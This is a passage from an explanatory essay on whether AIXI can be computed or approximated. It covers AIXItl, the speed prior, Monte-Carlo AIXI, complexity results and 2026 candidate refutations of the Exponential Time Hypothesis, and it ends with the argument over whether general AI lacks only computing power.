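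Accepting an ε-optimal policy removes the problem. The agent can simply keep its current choice until another action looks better by more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.02, the agent in the table would start with right, switch to left at stage 2, where left is ahead by 0.025, and then stay with left, because the later gaps are all smaller. Since the estimates converge, the agent can switch only finitely often, and its final action is at most 0.02 worse than the best. The tolerance has to shrink from cycle to cycle so that the losses don't add up to more than ε. Leike and Hutter's proof rounds the values to a grid instead, which has the same effect. They also show that ε itself can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the restriction is a minor one.

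### Worlds that end

The other cause is the iterative value function. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture produce percepts for a while and then nothing more, and we can think of these as worlds that end. Take a world with one course of events for each plan. Write w(k) for a number that is 1 if the world still produces a percept in cycle k and 0 if it has ended, and γₖ for the discount on rewards in cycle k. Up to a constant factor, the values of a plan from cycle t on are:

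- iterative: (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · w(m), as m goes to infinity
- recursive: γₜrₜ · w(t) + … + γₘrₘ · w(m), as m goes to infinity

In the iterative version, the whole sum of rewards drops to zero if the world ever ends. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. The iterative value of the first action is zero, so the agent chooses the second. Leike and Hutter conclude that an agent of this kind doesn't maximise expected reward. The definition is a natural adaptation of the search that chess programs do, and it fails only because AIXI's worlds can end.

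It also makes the agent harder to compute, since the agent has to know whether a world lasts forever. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that puts half its weight on one special world and an eighth on the usual mixture of all worlds. In the special world, the first observations encode the number of a program. Action α then gives a reward of 1/2 in every cycle. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, but the world lasts only if the program prints forever. If it does, β is better by 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4 in the special world, and the other worlds can offset at most 1/8 of that. If the program stops printing, the iterative value of β is zero there, and α is better by 1/8 or more overall. Even an agent that only has to come within ε = 1/9 of the best value must therefore decide correctly every time whether the program prints forever, which is a Π₂ question.

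The recursive definition removes this difficulty. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so each further percept that the computer finds can only add to the estimated value of a plan. The agent divides this total by the weight of the history. Both quantities are lower semicomputable, so the result is limit computable. With a margin of ε to handle ties, the agent is limit computable too, even with an infinite horizon. It is still uncomputable on some machines. If β gives reward only when the program stops, the same construction makes the ε-optimal agent solve the halting problem.

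In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is as natural to read these endings as ignorance as it is to read them as death, since a program that stops producing output has merely failed to make a prediction. On this reading, the missing probability could belong to any continuation, and a cautious agent would assume the worst one. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward, and the resulting values are exactly the recursive ones. Wyeth and Hutter prove that these values are lower semicomputable before the agent conditions on its history. This is a stronger property than limit computability, but, as they point out, it doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI.

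AIXI may not be the best ideal to approach. It explores too little to correct a misleading prior, so in some worlds its results stay below the best achievable ones forever. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows AIXI only when there is little left to learn, and otherwise explores for a stretch of time. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall tends to zero in every computable random world. Leike and Hutter show that a version of BayesExp built from near-best policies keeps this property and is limit computable.

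### What a bigger computer buys

For every history, the output of the anytime algorithm for ε-optimal recursive AIXI becomes an ε-optimal action after a finite amount of computation and never changes again. For any finite list of histories, a sufficiently large and fast computer could therefore find an ε-optimal action for each one. In this sense, ever larger computers approach AIXI, but we can't say the same of the iterative version with discounting.

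But the buyer can't find out how large the computer needs to be. If a program could calculate a sufficient number of steps for each history, the agent would be computable, and on some reference machines it is not. On those machines, no computable limit on the number of steps is always enough, for the same reason that the busy beaver numbers outgrow every computable function. Even a billionfold upgrade isn't guaranteed to improve the agent. The action it chooses after a billion steps may be worse than the one it chooses after a million, since its estimates can move away from the right value before they come back.

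A researcher can measure how much reward a smaller and a larger computer each earn on the tasks she cares about, and she may well find that the larger one earns more. But this doesn't tell her how close either computer is to AIXI. The agent also has to act in every cycle, even if its calculation hasn't settled, and a bad early action can have consequences that no later computation can undo.

### What a halting oracle would add

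An ordinary halting oracle would be enough to run ε-optimal recursive AIXI for any chosen ε, because it would let the agent know when to stop calculating. After each stage of the anytime algorithm, the agent could use the oracle to check whether a program that continues the algorithm and stops at the first change of answer would ever halt. Since the ε-optimal version's answer eventually settles, the oracle will at some point show that the program would never halt, and the agent can then act.

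This procedure can fail for the exactly optimal version. If two actions are tied and the order of their estimates keeps changing, the reply is "yes" at every stage and the agent waits forever. A second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that can use the ordinary oracle, could determine whether the wait will ever end, so it is enough for exactly optimal recursive AIXI. Nobody has shown that an ordinary oracle is too weak for this. For iterative AIXI with discounting, a second-level oracle is enough for the ε-optimal version and a third-level one for the exact version.

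The hierarchy of oracles has no highest level, because the self-defeating program from the halting problem can also call an oracle. Each stronger oracle allows a larger class of programs, with a halting problem that the oracle cannot solve.

Theorists have found one way around this, using a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probable output of programs that may query the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses a program that queries the oracle about which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other one. The oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random, so that both outputs are equally likely. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses them to model agents that have to predict other agents as capable as themselves.

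It seems very unlikely that anyone will ever find a halting oracle in nature, and AI theorists use hypercomputers mainly to ask what an impossible program would do if it could run. If someone claimed to have built a machine that solves the halting problem, others could test it on only finitely many programs, and an ordinary computer with a long enough list of answers would pass the same tests.

### Neth's dilemma

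A computable approximation of AIXI would have to predict with a computable approximation of the Solomonoff prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that such an approximation loses much of what makes the prior attractive.

Critics object that the prior depends on the choice of reference machine. For example, a string of zeros is simplest on one machine if it continues with zeros, but on a stranger machine if it switches to ones. Defenders reply that the effect of this choice eventually disappears. The priors for any two machines agree on which events have probability zero, so by a standard theorem their predictions almost surely converge as the data accumulate. Critics also object that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders reply that we can approximate it.

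Neth argues that the two replies are incompatible. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of the two must then give positive probability to polarisation, where the same data drive them towards maximal disagreement.

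Suppose Ann is certain that the data come from a fair coin, while Bob gives a fair coin and an endless run of zeros a probability of 1/2 each. After ten zeros, Bob's probability for the endless run is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, and every further zero raises it. Ann's probability for it stays at zero, and she still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2. However many zeros they both see, they never agree. Two approximations of the Solomonoff prior can disagree in the same way, although neither Ann's prior nor Bob's is such an approximation.

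If we admitted only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, although the prior was supposed to learn any computable pattern. A defender might reply that her real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such probabilities, but he doubts that one could, because plausibly any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

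The dilemma applies to any single approximation, but the anytime algorithm is an endless series of them. For any fixed data, the series converges to the right prediction, and larger computers let us go further along it. Every computable sequence has a computable predictor that learns it, but no single computable predictor learns them all.

Letting the computer grow with the data, for instance by doubling the computing time with every new bit, doesn't help. If a program can calculate the growth schedule, the computer and its schedule together form a single computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. A schedule that always allowed enough time for the predictions to settle would work, but no program could calculate it. Computable predictors can still do well on every sequence that anybody ever meets, but none has a guarantee that covers all computable sequences.

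### A finite table

Leike and Hutter point out in their 2015 paper that AIXI's optimal policy is computable if its lifetime is fixed. For example, an agent might have two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, and live for ten cycles. Each cycle has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of action, observation and reward, so the agent may have to choose after any of 1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8⁹ = 153,391,689 histories. Its policy is a table with one bit for each history, or about 19 megabytes. Some table of this size contains exactly the actions AIXI would take, and a simple program could look them up on any phone.

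Nobody has a general method for finding the table. There are 2 to the power of 153,391,689 candidates, and picking the right one requires the same uncomputable program weights as before. For a very short lifetime and a convenient reference machine, somebody might prove which table is right, much as mathematicians determined the first five busy beaver numbers one at a time, but no program can find the right table for every lifetime. Leike and Hutter therefore treat fixed-lifetime AIXI as a function that takes the lifetime as input and returns a policy. That function is uncomputable, although every policy it returns is computable.

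So uncomputability rules out a program that works out the right behaviour for every number of cycles, but not a computer that behaves exactly like AIXI for a given number. The table soon becomes too large to store, though. For the same small agent with a lifetime of a hundred cycles, it would have about 3 × 10⁸⁹ entries, more than a billion for every atom in the observable universe.

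## What do the computable versions of AIXI cost?

A programmer who wants to run something like AIXI has to approximate it. She can limit the length and running time of the programs she considers, give slow programs less weight, or replace the class of all programs with a much smaller one. Any of these makes the agent or predictor computable. The first two still require far too much computation to run in practice. The third runs on an ordinary computer but leaves out most of the possible worlds that make AIXI general.

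### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, searches for good strategies rather than for possible worlds. Each candidate strategy is a program of at most l bits that reads the history and, within t steps, prints an action and an estimate of the total reward to expect if the program chooses all the remaining actions.

AIXItl admits a program only if there is a formal proof that its estimate never exceeds its true expected reward, whatever the history. Each cycle, it follows the admitted program with the highest estimate. Without the proof requirement, a short program that always prints "one trillion" would win every cycle. The true expected reward is calculated using ξ, AIXI's mixture of worlds. No program can compute ξ, but one can compute lower bounds on the true value, because running more programs only ever adds to the total.

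The agent then works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it goes through every string of up to L bits, where L is a third limit that the user sets, and checks whether the string is a proof of this kind. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that have one.
2. In each cycle, it runs all the programs it has kept on the history so far. If a program hasn't finished after t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to zero.
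3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.
4. It adds the new percept to the history and returns to step 2.

A different program may win each time, so every candidate has to cope with histories that other programs produced.

Hutter proves that the winning estimate is always at least as high as the estimate of any program that respects the limits l and t and has a proof of up to L bits. He therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than these programs. But the theorem compares guaranteed estimates, not rewards. Suppose one program would earn 40, but the best estimate anyone can prove for it is 5, while another would earn 7 and has a proof for 7. AIXItl follows the second. If rewards are never negative, any program can qualify by always printing an estimate of zero, but then its good actions don't raise its estimate. In his abstract, Hutter claims superiority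 over "any other time t and length l bounded agent", but this holds only for agents whose good performance can be shown by a short proof.

### The universe as a computer

There are about 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, and each may run for t steps, so a cycle of AIXItl takes time of order t · 2ˡ. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. He based this on a quantum-mechanical limit on how quickly a system can pass from one distinguishable state to another. The limit is proportional to the system's energy, and for one kilogram of matter it is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

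Because 2³⁹⁹ is slightly more than 10¹²⁰, programs of about 400 bits, or 50 characters of plain text, would exhaust the universe's computing capacity in a single cycle. This is true even with t = 1, which is too little time for a program to do anything useful. If each program gets a billion steps, the limit falls to about 369 bits, and a computer a billion times as powerful as the universe would raise it by only 30 bits.

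The formula also leaves out the first step, a search through about 2ᴸ possible proofs. AIXItl runs this search only once, but a proof about a program has to specify that program, so for most programs L must be larger than l. The search would therefore exhaust the universe's computing resources before the agent took its first action.

### Universal search

AIXItl gives every program the same number of steps. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a better way to divide the time for problems where a program can check a proposed solution, such as finding the prime factors of a number. In phase i, his universal search runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and checks anything the program prints. In phase 3, for example, a one-bit program gets four steps, a two-bit program gets two, and a three-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and gives each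 program twice as many steps.

If some program p solves the problem in t steps, including the check, universal search needs at most about 4 · 2^|p| · t steps, even if nobody knows p. The factor 2^|p| doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so Levin's method is as fast as the best algorithm, up to a constant factor. That constant, 4 · 2^|p|, is about four million for a 20-bit program and about 4 × 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit program, which is still very short by the standards of practical software.

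Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) reduces the multiplicative constant to 5 and extends the idea to problems whose answers are hard to check. The user supplies any program that computes the right answers, however slowly. Hutter's algorithm then divides its time between three tasks:

- It searches for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a certain time bound.
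- It calculates these time bounds for the input at hand, to find the fastest program proved correct so far.
- It runs that program.

For every program p with a provable time bound t_p(x) on input x, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c.

The constants d and c depend on p but not on x, and they account for most of the running time. The constant c grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the shortest proof that p is correct, and d as 2 to the power of the combined length of p and the program for its time bound. If that proof takes 1,000 bits, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The first term exceeds c for large enough inputs, but if p runs in polynomial time with ordinary constants, no one could store an input that large.

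Neither universal search nor Hutter's algorithm makes AIXI computable. Universal search requires a way to check answers, and Hutter's algorithm requires a program that already gives correct ones. AIXItl could serve as that program, and Hutter's algorithm would then eventually find a much faster program that provably behaves the same way, if one exists, but nobody knows whether one does.

### The speed prior

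In AIXItl, a program that needs one step too many counts for nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The Speed Prior* (2002) lets every program count, but less the longer it runs. It uses the phases of Levin's search:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Sᵢ(x), summed over all phases i = 1, 2, 3, …

where Sᵢ(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs p that print x, possibly followed by more, in phase i. A program that takes t steps to print x first does so in about phase |p| + log₂ t. Adding up its contributions from there on gives it a total weight of roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t. Of two equally long programs, one that takes a thousand times as many steps therefore gets a thousandth of the weight.

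The speed prior is computable because it gives less weight to slower programs. A six-state machine whose number of steps is a power tower of tens, for example, gets almost no weight. After phase i of the calculation, all later phases together can add at most 2^(−i) to a probability, so after 20 phases the remaining error is less than one millionth. The Solomonoff prior has no such bound, because slow programs keep their full weight.

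A computable predictor can still require an infeasible amount of computation. Predicting the next bit requires reducing the remaining uncertainty until it is small compared with S(x), which may itself be tiny. If most of S(x) comes from one program of length |p| with running time t, the calculation has to reach about phase 2|p| + log₂ t, which takes around 2^(2|p|) · t steps. For a 200-bit program, this is around 2^400 · t steps, which again reaches Lloyd's limit.

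*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter, 2016) examines what speed priors can predict. Schmidhuber's prior learns every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, and the paper's own variant also learns random processes whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. The paper gives a doubly exponential upper bound (2 to the power of an exponential) on the time needed to compute the variant, and proves that no polynomial-time algorithm computes either prior. Because both priors are computable, Putnam's argument implies that they fail on some computable sequences, which must be ones that no program can print in polynomial time. Schmidhuber considers it reasonable to give such sequences little weight, because he assumes that whatever process produced our data also had limited computing resources.

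### An approximation that runs

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes a version of AIXI that ordinary computers could run. It replaces both of AIXI's computationally demanding parts.

The agent considers context trees instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits, and the number of bits it uses can vary with the situation. There are 458,330 such trees for D = 5 and nearly 4 × 10⁹⁰ for D = 9. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, calculates the exact weighted average over all of them while updating only D + 1 counters for each new bit. The agent also simulates a limited number of random futures instead of searching the full tree of possible ones, and it runs more simulations of the actions that have looked best so far.

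The agent learned several small games from experience, without being told the rules. They included mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified poker, and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. On most of the smaller ones, its average reward came close to the best possible. The hardest was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and flee from ghosts, but it didn't learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them harmless.

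These were good results for a general method in 2011, but we can infer little about AIXI from them because context trees are a small class of models. Suppose a 1 appears after every 2,000 zeros. A two-line program prints this sequence, and the Solomonoff predictor soon learns it. A tree that uses only the last 100 bits has the same input, all zeros, in the middle of a run and at its end, so it can never predict when the 1 will appear.

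Later work has mostly tried to enlarge the class without losing the shortcut. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), by Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng, presents an agent that describes its history with features written in formal logic, selects the useful ones, and applies context tree weighting to the result. They tested it on controlling simulated epidemics in large contact networks. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues, addresses planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions instead of searching for the best ones, and improves on those predictions one step at a time. They prove that its performance converges to AIXI's under suitable conditions, but its predictions still come from a universal mixture, so it is uncomputable too.

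### Planning in a known world

Planning may take a lot of computation even for an agent that knows the rules perfectly. One of the games that Veness and colleagues used is a standard example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and earns 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which uses up 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one noise from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two noises from the left, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 points. So the agent should listen at least twice before opening a door.

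The agent's plan has to cover every sequence of noises it might hear, so with three actions and two possible noises, there are 3¹⁰²³ (about 10⁴⁸⁸) different plans for ten cycles. A program can avoid listing them all by working backwards through the tree of possible futures, which has only 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) branches. It can process one branch at a time and reuse the memory, so the time grows exponentially with the number of cycles but the memory does not.

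*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, proves that such planning is PSPACE-complete. In their version, the input is a complete description of a world with finitely many states that the agent only partly observes, a number of cycles no larger than the number of states, and a target. The question is whether any plan reaches the target in expectation.

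Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (1999) proved that when planning has no limit on the number of cycles, it is undecidable whether any plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. They also proved that it is undecidable whether an agent that discounts later rewards can get a total above a threshold. In the discounted case, however, the only difficulty is comparing the best total with the threshold exactly. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 66 cycles adds less than 0.01, so a finite search gets within 0.01 of the best total.

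These results all concern the worst case, and individual problems can be much easier. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from another hard problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of places. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden. The proof that no shorter route exists was completed in May 2004 and took about 85 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Checking every possible route would have taken far more than Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations.

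### If P equalled NP

The computing requirements so far are mostly those of particular methods, and a better method might reduce them. The biggest advance would be a practical proof that P equals NP, meaning a fast way to find anything that is quick to check.

We can check whether a program prints the data x within t steps by running it for t steps. Deciding whether any program of a given length does so is therefore in NP, as long as t is at most polynomial in the size of x. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could find the shortest such program in polynomial time by trying successive lengths and fixing the program's bits one by one.

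If P equalled NP, prediction with a time-limited Solomonoff prior would also become feasible. Let Mᵗ(x) be the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs that print x within t steps. This is the fraction of coin-toss sequences that make the reference machine print x in time. Computing it means counting those sequences, which may be harder than finding one, but Larry Stockmeyer showed in the 1980s that approximate counting is not much harder than solving problems in NP. An algorithm could therefore calculate Mᵗ(x) to within 1% in polynomial time, and the prediction Mᵗ(x1)/Mᵗ(x) to within about 2%.

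An agent also has to plan, and P = NP is not known to make PSPACE problems easy. Making them easy would require the stronger result P = PSPACE. An agent that combined Mᵗ with exhaustive planning would then be feasible if t and the agent's lifetime were at most polynomial.

None of this would make M computable. Calculating Mᵗ would take time polynomial in t, but no computable choice of t is always large enough. Putnam's argument doesn't depend on running time, so it applies to fast predictors too.

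P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, point out that a proof that P equals NP wouldn't necessarily provide an algorithm fast enough to use. Levin's universal search is an example. Anyone could program it today, and if P equals NP, it already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, but its constant factor would probably make it useless.

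### If there were no one-way functions

Predicting well on average requires a weaker assumption than P = NP. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all randomly chosen inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Most modern cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that any exist.

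If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which turn a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and the generator and its seed together make a program of 1,000 bits. A predictor based on Mᵗ, with enough time to run that program, would make at most 1,000 errors, because each error rules out programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. An efficient predictor would do hardly better than guessing and would make about 500,000 errors. A short, fast program produces this sequence, so the difficulty of predicting it doesn't come from uncomputability.

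Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved a converse in 1990. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient program can predict data from any efficient random process almost as well as if it knew the process, on average over the data. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023), Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima build on this result and on Solomonoff's theory to show that machine learning would do very well in "Pessiland". This is Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some NP problems are hard even on average, yet no one-way functions exist, so people have neither fast algorithms nor secure cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima's algorithms work for data from unknown and changing sources. They take time exponential in the data's "computational depth", which is roughly how much shorter the data's best description becomes when programs may run longer.

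These guarantees are weaker than those that P = NP would give, because they hold only on average and only for data from an efficient process. The predictor could still fail on data from a slow process.

Rumours of progress in this direction circulated in November 2026. Basu and Sabin report that Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back cryptographic results. They add that no AI had publicly broken a widely used modern encryption method. Even breaking one would show only that one particular function was not one-way.

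### The candidate refutations of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that, if correct, would disprove a different hardness conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call these results "candidate refutations" in *From AGI to ASI*.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n on/off switches so that they satisfy a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches. A rule might say "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. The new algorithms count all the valid settings in about

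2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction of n in the exponent eventually falls below any fixed δ, though extremely slowly.

In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules, but we can't count each rule's settings separately because the rules share switch 2. The method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture, (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which makes the count 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the rules no longer share a switch and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, we can work back to the count of 5 at T = 0. The full algorithm does the same with many mixtures at once.

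The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is probably false, but the proofs against it remain candidates until an independent review confirms them. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are reviewing the work with Ryan Williams, and have warned that their participation is not a certification. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". He also noted that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH, and that two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*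 (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false.

Nobody will run these algorithms. Dias and Lima calculate that with C = 3, the general bound beats trying every setting only for more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. When they extracted the actual constants from OpenAI's main proof, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, they found no guaranteed gain until the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026) improves Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with the help of Anthropic's own models, but finds that it still needs about 2⁴²⁰ rules to overtake the best older algorithms, even in a favourable case.

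The theoretical consequences are also limited. Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold, almost unchanged, under an older conjecture from 1990, which allows slightly faster algorithms but still rules out a running time like 2^(n^0.99). Fortnow points out that the new method doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

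Searching for short programs is a good example. The usual translation of "some 400-bit program prints this data within a million steps" into a 3-SAT problem needs at least one switch for every step. With a million switches, the new bound is about 2^706,000 steps even if C is only 1, whereas trying all the programs takes about 2^400 times a million steps.

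## Does AIXI show that general AI lacks only computing power?

The hardware claim holds that general AI is out of reach only for lack of computing power. AIXI seems to support it, because its definition fits on two lines and only the calculation stands in the way. The argument has three steps:

1. AIXI is an optimal general agent.
2. Only a lack of computing power prevents us from running it.
3. So general AI lacks only computing power.

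The second step is false for any machine that performs finitely many operations. It holds for a machine that completes infinitely many, but then the conclusion doesn't apply to hardware that anyone could build. The first step also has problems, because AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine that somebody has to choose.

### Which kind of computing power?

No program computes AIXI's actions in every situation, however large the computer. Larger computers can at best approach a near-optimal version of AIXI, and nobody can calculate in general how large they have to be.

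Even if a machine could instantly run any finite number of steps, its user would have to choose the number and couldn't tell whether a larger one would change the recommended action.

An accelerating machine, which completes infinitely many steps in one second, could find the action that near-optimal AIXI chooses. It could write its current choice in a reserved square and overwrite it whenever another action looked clearly better. For near-optimal AIXI, the choice changes only finitely many times, so after one second the square would hold the final answer. The second step of the argument is therefore true for this machine. But the conclusion is then that general AI lacks only a machine that nobody knows how to build and that may be physically impossible. The argument seems to support buying more chips only because "computing power" means something different in the second step than in the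 third.

If such machines existed, they would also weaken the first step, because a world containing them could produce sequences that AIXI's predictor never learns to predict.

### A dispute from 2016

Two commenters on an online forum argued about this in the autumn of 2016. One cited AIXI as evidence that a few lines of code would be enough for AI at or above the human level, given infinite computing resources and some vagueness about goals. The other replied that AIXI is uncomputable, and that we would have no idea how to make a machine behave intelligently even if it had unlimited memory and could do any finite number of steps at once.

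The defender's opening claim is defensible if "infinite" means infinitely many completed steps. But the defender was wrong to add that AIXI is uncomputable only on real computers and that the calculation would finish with infinite speed and memory. The definition of "computable" already allows unlimited memory and any finite amount of time. As the critic pointed out, a machine that could finish the calculation could also solve the halting problem.

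The defender then argued that the calculation is not really infinite. The Solomonoff prior gives long programs very little weight, so the computer could prune them as a chess program prunes bad lines of play. A sum whose terms shrink towards zero can also have a finite value.

The sum has a finite value but isn't computable. Suppose we number all programs and add up 1/2ⁿ for every n for which program n stops. The total lies between 0 and 1, and everything after the tenth term adds at most 1/1,024. We can therefore prune those later terms with little error, but to calculate the first ten we have to know which of the first ten programs stop. Greater accuracy requires settling this for more programs, and no general method can do that. AIXI's sum has the same problem, and pruning by length doesn't solve it because the short programs that are still running remain. A chess program can skip a line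 of play when it can show that the line won't affect the result, but a short program that hasn't printed anything yet might still affect AIXI's choice.

When pressed further, the defender said that infinite resources will never exist, and that the claim had only been that AI would be easy with a magical oracle. This version is much more plausible, but it is no longer a claim about hardware.

### Would we really have no program?

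The critic was right that AIXI is uncomputable, but went too far in saying that we wouldn't know how to program a machine that could do any finite number of steps instantly. Hutter had published AIXItl, a finite program, long before 2016. Its running time wouldn't matter on such a machine, so the user could allow strategies and proofs of up to a trillion bits each.

The critic could fairly answer that AIXItl's theorem concerns the rewards it can prove, not the rewards it gets, so nobody has shown that it would behave intelligently. But this objection doesn't apply to prediction. We could write a program that runs every program of up to a million bits for 10²⁰⁰ steps, drops those that don't match the data, and goes with the weighted majority of the rest. If some program of 10,000 bits prints the data within the time limit, this predictor makes at most 10,000 errors, however long the data is,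 because each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. We know how to write this program and can prove what it does, so all we lack is an absurdly powerful computer to run it.

We could turn the predictor into an agent by adding an exhaustive search through possible futures. But there is no similar guarantee for the agent's actions, because an agent that never tries an action may never learn its consequences.

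*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that some programs do almost as well as AIXI on a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent's score is its expected reward over all computable worlds, with more weight on simpler worlds. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI.

The proof uses a table of stored actions. Suppose each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. Rewards after the first 44 cycles then make up less than 1% of the greatest possible total. A program can store AIXI's actions for those 44 cycles, do anything afterwards, and still come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. The critic's imaginary machine could easily store such a table, but there is no general method for filling it in. So the critic was partly right. Part of what we lack is knowledge of which program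 to run, and running programs faster doesn't always supply it.

### What Hutter and Legg claimed

In the abstract of a talk, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, Hutter writes that his theory "reduces all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions", which sounds a lot like the hardware claim. But in the slides for his course, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he notes that the AI problem "remains non-trivial even when ignoring computational aspects", and he describes his aim as a mathematical rather than computational definition of intelligence.

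The two statements are compatible. We need a definition to say what a general agent should calculate, even with unlimited computing power. Once we have one, we can ask how to calculate it, or something close to it. That is a computational question, but the answer depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Finding the prime factors of a large number is also purely computational, and a better algorithm can help far more than a faster machine. Hutter puts "solution" in quotation marks when he calls AIXI a formal solution of the AI problem, and he says that it has to be approximated in practice.

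His word "all" is harder to defend. In the same talk he lists 18 traits of intelligence and says how AIXI includes each one. Some of his explanations are convincing, such as planning as the search through possible futures and induction as the universal prior updated on the data. For vision, he says that the observation is a camera image, and he expects the ability to interpret it to emerge. For self-preservation, he says that the reward depends on the state of the robot's components. Somebody has to set up the reward that way, because AIXI's own calculations don't determine it.

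In his thesis, Legg asks whether having a mathematical definition means that AI has been solved. He answers "Not quite", because the theory assumes infinite computing resources. He lists several attempts to scale AIXI down, including AIXItl, and judges that none comes close to AIXI's power.

Legg also thinks researchers should aim to predict sequences whose source has limited computing resources, since predicting all computable sequences is hopeless. But he says nobody knows how best to characterise such sequences, let alone how to learn to predict them efficiently. AIXI leaves this conceptual question open because its definition includes every program.

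He suspected that someone might first discover a powerful algorithm, and that the sequences it handled well would then show which kind of simplicity matters. He listed artificial neural networks among the techniques that might suddenly advance. He wrote that whether the computers of 2008 were already powerful enough would depend on the algorithm. The critic of 2016 similarly said that, for all anyone knew, general AI could run on an ordinary PC. A definition that ignores computing resources gives no estimate of the minimum hardware needed.

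### Solving the problem with unlimited computing first

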